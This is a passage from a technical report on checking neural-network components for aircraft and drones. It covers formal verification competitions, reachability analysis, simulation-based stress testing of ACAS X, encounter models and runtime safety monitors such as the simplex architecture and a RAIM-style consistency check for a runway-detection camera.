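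A company's own staff might not match these results, because specialists choose each tool's settings. But participants had to choose them before the organisers published the final test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). SuperSimple, a basic tool meant to show what non-experts could achieve, settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu checks.

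Solvers can also give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, including the winner, which gave one. Some errors come from ordinary bugs and others from rounding, because computers store numbers to a limited precision while the proofs rely on exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's safeguards against rounding errors came with no guarantee.

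A false proof is dangerous, whereas a false counterexample does little harm because engineers can run the network on it and see that the network behaves correctly. In the competition, a false proof can usually be caught only if another tool finds a counterexample. In one problem, with 200 checks on small image networks, a tool called ACT reported a proof for every check, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but the people who set the problem had removed most of the checks with known counterexamples, leaving few that could expose a false proof.

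Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require solvers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. This would be especially useful in aviation because, under EASA's proposal on tools with verified output, the solver itself might then not need to be qualified. Until then, a company would be wise to run at least two unrelated solvers.

### From one output to a whole flight

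A proof about a network covers one piece of advice at one moment. In flight, the aircraft follows the advice, and the network then receives new inputs. Every output could satisfy its property while the sequence still leads to a collision, for example if the advice keeps switching between left and right. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

Reachability analysis tries to determine whether a neural network's advice could lead an aircraft into a forbidden zone. It begins with a set of possible positions and speeds and calculates what the network could advise anywhere in that set. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate a larger set that contains every state the aircraft could be in one step later, and repeats the process for each step. If none of the sets touches the forbidden zone, the aircraft is safe for the period analysed.

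Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 problems. One problem is VerticalCAS, the research system that advises climbs and descents, here in the form of nine networks with 100 hidden units each. The intruder is 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards it. For the next ten seconds, the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet. Each second, the analysis updates two numbers:

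- new relative height = *h* − *v* − *a*/2
- new climb rate = *v* + *a*

Here *h* is the intruder's height relative to the aircraft, *v* is the aircraft's climb rate in feet per second and *a* is the pilot's acceleration. The pilot may respond to the advice more or less strongly within set limits. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, analyzed a pilot who always responds with medium strength and one who always makes the worst permitted choice, and their results all matched.

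| Initial descent rate | Medium response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 ft/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 ft/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Every row uses the same networks, so the verdicts differ because of the aircraft's motion and the pilot's response. At 28.5 feet per second, no network could have kept to the rule. Even if the pilot starts from the full 133 feet and immediately pulls up at a third of the acceleration of gravity, the strongest response allowed, the gap shrinks to about 97 feet after two seconds.

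"Safe" and "unsafe" also have a narrow meaning here. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from meeting horizontally and the analysis covers the first ten, so it ends 15 seconds before they would meet. Breaking the rule in that time doesn't mean a near-collision has happened, and a proof that the aircraft follows the rule doesn't cover the moment when they pass. A safety argument would also have to cover the remaining 15 seconds.

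Longer analyses are difficult because each step adds slack to the set, and the slack accumulates. In another problem, a network has to bring a simulated quadrotor drone to a given height and hold it there, over five seconds and 50 control steps. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only after the range of each starting position and speed was cut to a hundredth of its original width. With the original ranges, JuliaReach's sets grew too large to prove that the drone behaves correctly, although it may well do so from all of those starting states.

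A proof can also depend on how often the network updates its command. Three tools proved that a network could control a pendulum as required when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, modeled the network as reacting continuously and found a violation. A proof for an aircraft would also depend on the network's update rate, so a faster onboard computer could be a reason to repeat the analysis.

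The networks in these problems have at most 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. That is large enough for a compact collision-avoidance or flight-control network, but far too small for most camera systems.

### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

Unlike most teams, ACAS Xu's developers have the advantage of a table of the intended answers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that networks alone lose some of the table's information, and describes a hybrid design, Safety Net, that avoids the loss.

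After training, engineers run the network on every entry in the table. Wherever its advice differs, they keep the original entry in a list of exceptions. In flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. If the network were wrong on 1 per cent of a 2-gigabyte table, the exceptions would take up about 20 megabytes, plus some space to record where each one belongs. A more accurate network shortens the list, but the advice at the table's entries is correct either way.

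A real encounter usually falls between table entries. If the system rounds each encounter to the nearest entry, the engineers have already checked every input the network will receive and don't need a solver to compare it with the table. If the network receives the exact measurements instead, its behaviour between entries is still unchecked, so a solver remains useful. Either way, the design reproduces any mistake in the table, and it can't be used for a landing-pad detector, which has no such table.

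### What carries over to another aircraft

A company developing a collision-avoidance network for an air taxi could use the same solvers if they support its type of network. It could often keep the form of the properties too. For example, "If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, turn right" is a reasonable starting point for many aircraft.

The company needs to change the numbers in the properties to suit its own aircraft. The first Reluplex property applies only when the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound at sea level. An air taxi will never fly that fast, so the property would hold on every flight regardless of what the network does. The strong-turn property covers the widest range of situations, but it applies only at 100 feet per second or more, which excludes hovering. The limit of 1,500 in the first property refers to the scores of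 particular networks and may be meaningless for a network trained on another scale. For reachability analysis, the company also needs equations for its own aircraft, including how quickly the aircraft or its pilot responds.

The old proofs don't apply to the new network, or even to the old one after retraining. But new proofs take little computing time when the network is small. At three seconds per check, a solver would finish all 186 ACAS Xu checks in under ten minutes, so engineers could repeat them after each change. Deciding which properties and ranges suit the new aircraft takes more effort.

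### Why camera images resist proof

Each ACAS Xu input has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "far away" as a range of distances. But a network that processes camera images takes in the brightness values of thousands or millions of pixels, and no simple range of those values means "a landing pad in fog".

Most proofs about images start from one picture and let each pixel become slightly brighter or darker. The solver tries to show that the network's answer stays the same for all the resulting pictures. This is a sensible way to describe sensor noise, but it doesn't work for fog. Suppose a white pad marking has a brightness of 200 and the tarmac around it has a brightness of 80. A light fog might raise the tarmac to 140 and leave the marking at 200, which makes the pad fainter but still visible. To cover that picture, the proof has to let each pixel change by up to 60. But that also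 allows a picture in which the marking and the tarmac are both at 140 and the pad is invisible. No detector could find the pad in every allowed picture, so the solver would correctly refute the property, even though a detector doesn't need that property to work in fog.

The MLEAP Consortium distinguishes changes to pixels from changes to the domain, the objects, the scene and the whole scenario. Moving to a different city changes most of these at once, and the new pictures aren't small variations on the old ones. Such changes can make a network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include a network for reading traffic signs that was right on 96 per cent of German test pictures, 88 per cent of Belgian ones and 82 per cent of Chinese ones, on the types of sign that the countries share. A proof about small changes to the German pictures would not have revealed that drop. For this network and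 two similar ones, the solvers refuted up to 36 of the 45 pixel-level properties and proved none.

Researchers have also tried describing a physical change and calculating which pixel values it can produce. In the competition's MetaRoom problem, a camera in a room moves or turns slightly while a network identifies an object. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties. But a typical movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, which an air taxi at 30 metres per second covers in less than a millionth of a second. Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network, so the solver works with a few inputs such as the aircraft's position. The proof covers the generated images and applies to real ones only as far as the two match.

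## Searching for failures in simulation

Solvers can prove properties of small neural networks over a few seconds of flight, but they can't handle a complete drone or air taxi with its cameras, software and surrounding traffic. Engineers can still run such a system in a simulator and search for failures. Like any test, this can miss failures in cases that weren't tried, but it works with software of any size because it doesn't require analyzing how the software works internally.

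### The simulation loop

A simulation test has four parts. The scenario generator sets how a run begins and what happens in it, such as where two aircraft start and when one of them turns. The simulator calculates how the aircraft move and what their sensors detect. The system under test responds to the sensor readings, which changes how its aircraft moves, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. The failure criterion then determines whether the run counts as a failure.

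In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) built such a loop to test prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb, descend or level off. In each run, two aircraft carrying the system approach each other. Once per simulated second, ACAS Xa receives new readings and the aircraft move. Pilots follow the first advice after five seconds and any later change after three. A run fails if there is a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

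ACAS Xa looks up its advice in a table and contains no neural network. But the researchers had just the finished program, so they could only feed it inputs and read its outputs. They could have tested a neural network the same way.

What a simulation can show depends on how engineers choose the scenarios.

| Use | Choice of scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Each kind as often as in service | An estimated failure rate |
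| Importance sampling | Dangerous kinds more often, with a correction afterwards | An estimated rate for rare failures, from fewer runs |
| Guided search | Whatever leads towards a failure | Examples of failures, without a rate |

### Random sampling

With random sampling, the estimated failure probability is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. The typical relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so 100 failures give an error of about 10 per cent. If one encounter in 10,000 ends in a near collision, collecting 100 failures takes a million runs. If the probability is one in a billion, it takes 100 billion runs. When no run fails, engineers can use the 3/*n* rule.

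Developers used large sets of simulated encounters to compare ACAS Xa with TCAS, the older system that it is meant to replace. Lee and colleagues report three such comparisons:

| Simulated encounters | Near-collision probability with TCAS | With ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

ACAS Xa did better in every set of encounters, but its benefit varied threefold, and near collisions were far more common in the last set. These figures depend on the encounters as much as on the software.

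They are also probabilities per encounter, not per hour. To get an accident rate, engineers need two more numbers:

collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability of a near collision in an encounter × probability that a near collision is an actual collision

The simulation supplies only the middle term. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the last term below 0.1 for conventional aircraft. Suppose an aircraft has one encounter per 100 hours, the middle term is 2 in 10,000 and the last is 0.1. The product is two collisions per 10 million hours.

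### Importance sampling

Most random runs are uneventful, so importance sampling makes the dangerous scenarios more frequent and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in service and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered generator. After *n* runs, the estimate is

(1/*n*) × the sum, over all failed runs, of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Suppose an intruder suddenly climbs in one encounter in 1,000, and a tenth of those encounters end in a near collision. If no other encounters do, the probability of a near collision is one in 10,000 per encounter. A team that simulated 10,000 ordinary encounters would expect one failure and would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

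Now the team makes the intruder climb in half of the runs. About 5,000 runs contain a climb and about 500 of them fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again one in 10,000. The typical error is about 4 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to match that.

The method depends on the team knowing where the danger is. If a single failure occurred in a run without a climb, its weight would be 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and it would triple the estimate. If the altered generator never produced some dangerous scenario, the estimate would omit that scenario's contribution, and the team could not tell from the results. The cross-entropy method, which Katz, Moss and colleagues describe, reduces the guesswork by adjusting the generator over several rounds, based on which scenarios have led to failures so far.

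### Adaptive stress testing

A developer who wants to repair a system needs to see how it fails. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It uses reinforcement learning, but here the algorithm learns to cause near collisions. Each sequence earns a score:

- a bonus if it ends in a near collision, or otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft
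- the logarithm of the probability of every step along the way

The distance penalty steers the search towards closer passes, and the logarithms of the probabilities steer it towards more likely behaviour. For example, if one near collision needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 0.01, and another needs two manoeuvres with a probability of 0.05 each, the logarithms total −4.6 and −6.0, so the single manoeuvre scores higher.

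The ACAS X simulator has too many parts for a search to control each one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the algorithm instead picks the seeds, the starting numbers a computer uses to generate random values. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the seeds determined how the pilots flew when they were not following advice.

The researchers searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 rounds of search for each, and found near collisions in 18. In one, ACAS Xa told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below, and ACAS Xa reversed its advice too late. With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found a near collision. In some of these, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two about who should climb, and all three ended up with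 the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The team also ran ACAS Xa and TCAS side by side, looking for encounters in which only one of them failed. In 2,700 encounters, the search found ten in which only ACAS Xa had a near collision and 22 in which only TCAS did. Like the random sampling, this suggests that ACAS Xa is safer. The search also gave developers cases to study, such as ACAS Xa alerting later than TCAS when aircraft climb or descend very fast.

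The 18 per cent is the share of searches that succeeded when an algorithm controlled the pilots' manoeuvres, starting from positions that researchers had picked as likely to lead to trouble. Neither this figure nor any of the other counts is a failure rate. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the encounter is safe.

Engineers can apply the same search to another system once they have a simulator and a probability for each event. The search ranks failures by how likely they are according to those probabilities, so if the traffic model for an air taxi is partly guesswork, the ranking is too. Each failure it finds is still a sequence of events in which the software failed.

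### A competition to make drones fail

Since 2024, researchers have competed to find failures in PX4-Avoidance, an open-source system that steers drones around obstacles using a camera. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round. Each entry was a program that placed up to four boxes along a planned route, leaving the drone a way through. The drone failed a test if it came within 1.5 metres of a box, and closer passes earned the program more points. Tests with fewer boxes and shorter flights also scored higher.

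Six programs competed on six missions, with 200 simulations per mission. Each program found failures on at least five missions. The organisers then re-ran up to 20 tests per program and mission, five times each, because the same test can give different results. WOGAN-UAV, which trains a neural network to generate failures, won with 53.69 points to the runner-up's 52.00.

One simulation can take several minutes, so later work tries to screen out unpromising tests before running them in full. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) screens tests with a simplified simulator that is about ten times faster. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) instead uses a small neural network, trained on 2,716 simulations of one straight flight, to predict how close the drone will come to the boxes. For any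 other mission, the program rotates and shifts the route so that one leg lines up with the straight flight, uses the network to pick promising tests, and runs only those in the full simulator.

The new method found 375 failures in 900 simulations on three competition missions, a rate of 42 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the random generator that supplied its training data. Finding 375 failures at the random generator's rate would have taken about 3,840 simulations, while the new method used 3,616, including the training runs. The method therefore needs far fewer simulations only when the team reuses the network on further missions.

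The study also measured how well the network transferred to other missions. Its typical error was 0.50 metres on new tests of the straight flight, 0.71 metres on a mission that crossed the obstacle area once, 1.35 metres on one with two crossings and 1.46 metres on one with three. The network covered only one leg, so it could not account for boxes that the drone met again later. Although the 1.46-metre error was almost as large as the 1.5-metre threshold, 42 per cent of the simulations on that mission still produced failures. So a rough predictor is good enough for choosing tests if the full simulator decides the result.

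Varied tests did not guarantee varied flights. Shrinah and colleagues applied the 2026 scoring rules to their own results. Their box layouts were the most diverse of four programs on every mission, but the resulting flight paths ranked third or fourth for diversity. A company that counts different scenarios as coverage could overestimate how much flight behavior it has tested.

The *UAV Testing Competition*'s organisers hoped in 2024 to add trees, buildings, wind and changing light. ICST's 2026 page for the competition still describes tests that change only the size and position of objects, so the results provide little evidence of how drones handle glare or gusts.

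### Encounter models from radar records

Estimating a rate requires a scenario generator that produces encounters as often as they occur in real traffic. An encounter model does this for pairs of aircraft. The US model for crewed aircraft drew on almost 400,000 encounters from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States.

Katz, Moss and colleagues describe how researchers build such a model. They search radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close and record quantities such as altitude, speed, climb rate and turn rate. They then fit two Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each quantity depends on others. The first network represents how encounters begin, including, for example, that higher aircraft tend to fly faster. The second represents how each quantity changes from one moment to the next. To make a new encounter, a computer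 draws a starting situation from the first network and repeatedly applies the second.

A correlated model generates both aircraft together, because a controller who talks to both pilots makes their movements depend on each other. An uncorrelated model generates each aircraft separately, which suits pilots who fly by sight without a controller's help. Separate models are easier to reuse, since a team can pair an existing helicopter model with a new drone model.

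When only the mix of encounters changes, engineers can reweight old runs, as they can with pictures taken by day and at dusk. In the made-up example, if sudden climbs are ten times as common in another region, the weight of each failure rises from 0.002 to 0.02 and the estimate becomes one in 1,000. Reweighting works only if the old runs contain every kind of encounter that matters.

That condition does not hold for small drones. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, report that the existing models were not sufficient for assessing small drones below 500 feet. The models were built from data on aircraft with transponders, which reply to radar with their identity and altitude. Researchers needed records of how crewed aircraft behave in the low airspace where drones fly. *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations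 of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) takes them from the OpenSky Network, whose volunteers run ground receivers that pick up aircraft's position broadcasts. These records fill part of the gap, but aircraft that don't broadcast are missing from them as well. To model the drones' own movements, researchers have also used maps of infrastructure, since many drones will fly along structures such as power lines to inspect them.

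A model may not suit a new purpose, even in the same airspace. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters designed to trigger collision avoidance may be unsuitable for testing a system that keeps aircraft well clear of each other. Collision avoidance works mostly in the last minute before a possible collision, so a simulation of those encounters may start too late for a system that should act earlier.

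### Air taxis without a traffic record

An air taxi network that isn't flying yet has no recorded flight tracks to fit a model to, so Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, use an expert's judgement. They model an air taxi landing from below 500 feet as a series of choices that maximise a score. The score rewards landing and penalises flying backwards, speed near the ground, hard acceleration and abrupt changes in acceleration. The researchers fixed the weights for landing and flying backwards, and used the expert's judgement to set the other three.

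The expert sees two sets of simulated landings, made with different weights, and picks the more realistic one. The method allows for mistakes. If a candidate set of weights gives the landings in A an average score *R*_A and those in B a score *R*_B, the probability that the expert chooses A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)))

A candidate that scores A higher than B by 2 predicts that the expert will choose A with probability 0.88. When the expert does choose A, the program multiplies that candidate's probability by 0.88. If a candidate scores B higher by 2, the program multiplies its probability by 0.12 instead. The program then rescales the probabilities and asks about another pair. A few minutes of questions produce a usable model, and the final version adds some randomness so that the landings vary.

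This is a sensible way to start, and better than an engineer's unexamined guess at the weights. But it reflects what an expert finds realistic, which can't be checked against real flights until air taxis fly. It also doesn't estimate how often air taxis will meet other aircraft, which is the first term in the collision formula. Finally, it assumes that each aircraft can be generated independently, which will become doubtful once a traffic service coordinates many aircraft.

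### Collision avoidance for drones, helicopters and air taxis

Developers have made this kind of transfer with ACAS X itself. They calculate its table by working backwards from the moment of collision to find the best advice in each earlier situation. Three other versions use the same approach: ACAS Xu for larger uncrewed aircraft, ACAS sXu for small drones, and ACAS Xr for helicopters and other aircraft that take off vertically, including air taxis.

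ACAS Xa can ask an airliner to climb or descend at 2,500 feet per minute. Many drones and helicopters can't climb or descend that fast, so the newer versions use gentler climbs and descents and add turns. An air taxi could also slow down or hover, but Katz, Moss and colleagues report that studies found little benefit from speed changes so close to a collision. Speed changes may help more at longer range.

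The near-collision limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically are based on the size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller limits for small drones. Two drones that pass 200 feet apart at the same height have a near collision under the old limits but may not under the new ones. A lower near-collision rate could therefore result from the changed definition without any gain in safety. The new limits also require a new estimate of the probability that a near collision is an actual collision.

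TCAS relies on other aircraft having transponders. ACAS X can also take data from position broadcasts, radar and cameras. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. I*, the standard for ACAS Xu, covers a wide range of sensors and aircraft performance. For small drones, RTCA, the American standards body that works with EUROCAE on these systems, plans classes of equipment that account for size, weight and power (*Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 147 Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2024). A simulation with perfect sensors, like the one Lee and colleagues used, would miss much of what can go wrong with a small camera.

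ACAS Xr, the version that air taxis would use, was still unfinished in the spring. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments on the draft standard until 4 May, although RTCA had planned to publish in June. RTCA also scheduled guidance for December 2026 on validating new collision-avoidance systems, including the types of encounter model they need. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS worked as intended. Katz, Moss and colleagues see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

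### The gap between simulation and flight

To find out how far a simulator can be trusted, engineers fly a scripted scenario, run the same scenario in the simulator and compare results such as the path, the sensor readings, the time of each alert and the closest distance between aircraft. If the simulated closest distance is within 5 metres of the measured one in 95 per cent of flights, a simulated miss of 50 metres is fairly convincing, but a simulated miss of 4 metres could be a collision in a real flight.

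Teams often close the gap between simulation and real flight in stages. According to *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), the PX4 autopilot, on which the competition's avoidance system runs, supports software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop simulation before real flights. The first runs the flight software on an ordinary computer. The second runs it on the drone's own hardware with simulated sensor data, which can expose delays that don't show up on a fast desktop computer.

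During the development of ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The flights helped the team correct the simulation tools, find several performance problems and collect pilots' comments on the alerts. Airline pilots later flew with the system for nine months of normal operations, which led to further changes to the alerts and to how the system tracks other aircraft.

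Scripted flights have to keep the aircraft safely apart, so they can confirm the simulator's accuracy only in mild encounters. The near collisions that matter most lie outside the range anyone has flown, so engineers have to argue that the same physics and pilot behaviour hold in them too.

Pilot behaviour may be the weaker assumption. A climb at 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet per second, so each extra second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet. If real pilots took ten seconds to respond instead of the simulated five, the aircraft would end up 125 feet closer in height, which is more than the 100-foot limit for a near collision.

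Less evidence has been published on this gap for learned components. In *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*, Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues describe LINA, a shared Swiss test facility for autonomous aircraft. They observe that flight controllers which do well in simulation struggle in operation, where computing power is limited and conditions change quickly. They also warn that success against traffic that broadcasts its position does not carry over to airspace with paragliders, birds and hobby drones. Both points are based on the judgement of people who run tests rather than on measured differences between simulated and real flights.

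Other sites are preparing to test traffic services as well as aircraft. The programme of DLR's 2025 symposium, *Overcoming Challenges and Shaping the Future of Innovative Air Mobility*, includes work on a U-space test environment at DLR's national test centre for drones. Such a site could combine real aircraft with simulated traffic, so a drone could respond to a conflict without another aircraft coming near it.

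Some teams also build a digital twin, a simulation of one particular aircraft or place that takes in data from the real one. *Verification and validation for a digital twin for augmenting current SORA practices* is about a twin that predicts collision hazards from small, non-cooperative flying objects. As with any other simulator, the team has to compare a twin with real flights, and it has to repeat at least some of those comparisons after each update because the update can change the twin's predictions.

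### Using a simulator for another vehicle

A simulator is a collection of models, and a new vehicle rarely affects all of them. For example, a company that wants to use an airliner collision-avoidance simulator for a remotely piloted air taxi would probably need to change only some of its models.

| Part of the simulator | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Code that runs the loop and records results | Keep it and repeat its software tests |
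| Motion of the aircraft | Replace it, including hover and the effect of gusts, and check it in flight |
| Sensors | Measure their errors near buildings |
| Pilot's response | Measure the delay again, including the radio link |
| Other aircraft | Keep the models for types and airspace they already cover, and add drones |
| Failure criterion | Reconsider the distances for the new sizes of aircraft |

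Errors can combine, so replacing the parts separately isn't enough. A slightly late sensor and a slightly slow aircraft may each be acceptable, but together they can turn a miss into a collision. The company should therefore record the simulator's predictions for new flights before flying them, and accept the simulator only for the speeds, distances and weather in which those predictions prove accurate.

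How much flight testing the simulator needs depends on what the company wants to learn from it. A drone carrying the same camera can test much of the simulator if the company only wants to know whether a frozen detector finds the pad in an image. To learn whether the air taxi lands safely after a late detection, the company needs flights with the air taxi itself or with an aircraft that responds in nearly the same way.

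## Monitors that take over in flight

Proofs, tests and simulations done before a flight do not cover every situation the aircraft may meet. Engineers can add protection during the flight with a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks a component while it works and switches control to a fallback if something goes wrong. This arrangement is called runtime assurance. It suits learned components because the monitor and the fallback can be ordinary software, which aviation regulators already know how to approve.

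### The monitor, the switch and the fallback

The idea of a monitor that takes over in flight comes from control engineering. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Seto and others proposed the "simplex architecture" in 1998, and Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001. In this design, a simple, thoroughly checked controller protects the system while a more capable one, which nobody can check as thoroughly, handles most of the control. The standards body ASTM International published a practice for drones based on this idea in 2017. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

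ASTM surrounds the unproven function with four assured parts:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data and rejects, for example, a compass heading of 400 degrees
- a safety monitor, which compares the behaviour of the function or the aircraft with set limits
- a switch, which connects either the unproven function or a fallback to the aircraft
- one or more fallbacks, which keep the aircraft safe, often with reduced performance

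The designer sets two limits. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the safeguard has failed. The fallback takes over at the inner one, the trigger threshold, which must leave enough room to recover. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. It travels 7.5 metres in the half second the monitor takes to detect the problem and switch, then 37.5 metres while braking at 3 metres per second squared. The threshold must therefore be at least 45 metres from the edge, plus a margin for wind and position errors. With the same delay, an air taxi flying at 50 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 650 metres.

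After a takeover, the fallback may return control to the unproven function or keep it for the rest of the flight. ASTM advises designers to prevent rapid switching between the two. It also requires them to work out where a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it, because the aircraft is protected only there. For example, a monitor may detect at any height that a landing camera has lost the pad. If the only fallback is to climb away, and that needs 30 metres of height, the aircraft has no protection against this failure below 30 metres.

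Aviation has used such arrangements for years. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot, who fills the role of the unproven function in ASTM's terms.

### What a monitor can check

| What the monitor checks | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State of the aircraft | Drone is 45 metres from a boundary | A steady descent towards the wrong place |
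| Input to the model | Picture is unlike the training pictures | An error on a familiar kind of picture |
| Model's own uncertainty | Pad position is uncertain by over 2 metres | A confident error |
| ODD (the component's design conditions) | Visibility is below the minimum | A condition that nobody listed |

Monitors of the aircraft's state are the easiest to reuse with another model because they depend on quantities such as position and speed, not on how a network works. In a NASA project, Ancel et al. (2022) designed one that runs independently of the autopilot. It predicts when a drone will break a limit, selects a contingency, changes the autopilot's mode if necessary and keeps the remote pilot informed. Ancel et al. (2024) describe a later flight campaign whose monitors covered loss of navigation, loss of the radio link, obstacles that were too close and loss of control.

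A state monitor needs a reliable measurement of the quantity it checks. If the camera is the only source for the landing pad's position, the monitor can't detect that the aircraft is descending towards a car park instead.

Input monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are pictures unlike those in the training data. One common method reduces each training picture to a list of numbers and measures how far a new picture lies from the training pictures. The monitor rejects the new picture if the distance exceeds a threshold. If the threshold lets 99 per cent of familiar pictures pass, a monitor checking ten pictures a second will still reject 360 familiar pictures an hour. Engineers therefore usually set the monitor to raise an alarm only after several rejections in a row, which also delays the response to a real problem.

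*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a GE report published by the FAA, describes a hypothetical system that uses an input filter and steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. An existing network trained on simulated afternoon pictures had an average squared error of 3.3 on other afternoon pictures and 68.9 on night pictures. A good filter would stop the night pictures from reaching the network.

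Another network, trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night pictures, did better at night, but its error of 15.7 was still at least four times its error in any daytime condition. Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to whether the network is wrong. A filter that blocks unfamiliar pictures would let these night pictures through, because the training data included many like them.

Paul and colleagues acknowledge that one network cannot catch its own errors on valid pictures, so they use three cameras, each with its own filter and network. They require an alarm when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This helps when the errors differ, but if lighting misleads all three networks in the same way, their estimates agree and the alarm does not go off.

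Software monitors the ODD by using instruments such as a clock or a visibility sensor to compare current conditions with the written description. Torens and Gupta plan to build such a monitor from the same ODD description as their test scenarios, so any condition missing from it would be neither tested nor monitored.

Each kind of monitor has gaps, so engineers combine them. The templates for autonomous system safety arguments by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide for separate guards on the environment, the component's health and the component's behaviour.

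### A consistency check for a landing camera

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent study of an uncertainty monitor for landing. The network it describes finds the four corners of a runway in a picture, and other software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. For each corner coordinate, the network outputs an estimate and a standard deviation σ, its own measure of the estimate's likely error.

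Nobody labels the training pictures with the right σ. The network learns it from the score that training minimises, which for one coordinate has the standard form

error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If the error is 4 pixels, a σ of 1 gives a score of 8, a σ of 4 gives 1.9 and a σ of 20 gives 3.0. Training therefore penalises both overconfidence and needless caution, and the best σ matches the typical error.

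The researchers used 10,093 pictures for training and 1,261 for validation. Three versions of the network placed the corners with average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. The version they examined further was slightly overconfident, and they suggest that its standard deviations would need to be about 20 per cent larger for safety-critical use.

These standard deviations are trustworthy only on pictures like the training data. On unfamiliar pictures, the network can be badly wrong and report a small σ. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a second check, adapted from a method called RAIM that GPS receivers use to find faulty satellite signals. It works because the four corners supply more information than the calculation needs:

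1. The four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. Software finds the position and orientation that fit the coordinates best.
2. It calculates where the corners of the real runway, whose locations are known, would appear from there.
3. It compares these points with the network's estimates, divides each difference by its σ, and adds up the squares, with a correction for the fitting.
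4. If the total is too large, it rejects the whole set of estimates.

If the errors follow the predicted distributions, the total has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each spare coordinate. The probability that it exceeds a threshold *x* by chance is e^(−*x*/2), so a threshold of 13.8 rejects one good picture in 1,000. At 30 pictures a second, that is 108 good pictures rejected per hour of use.

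The 20 per cent correction matters because underestimating σ makes false alarms more common. If the true errors are 1.2 times as large as predicted, the total grows by a factor of 1.44, and the same threshold rejects about one good picture in 120, eight times as many as when σ is correct.

To test the check, the researchers moved the estimated far end of the runway by 184 metres in every validation picture. No aircraft position could fit both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, and the totals for the faulty estimates were clearly separate from the normal totals. This is good evidence that the check can detect one large, artificial fault, but it doesn't show what share of the network's own mistakes the check would catch. The researchers say they still need to validate the method on real-world pictures.

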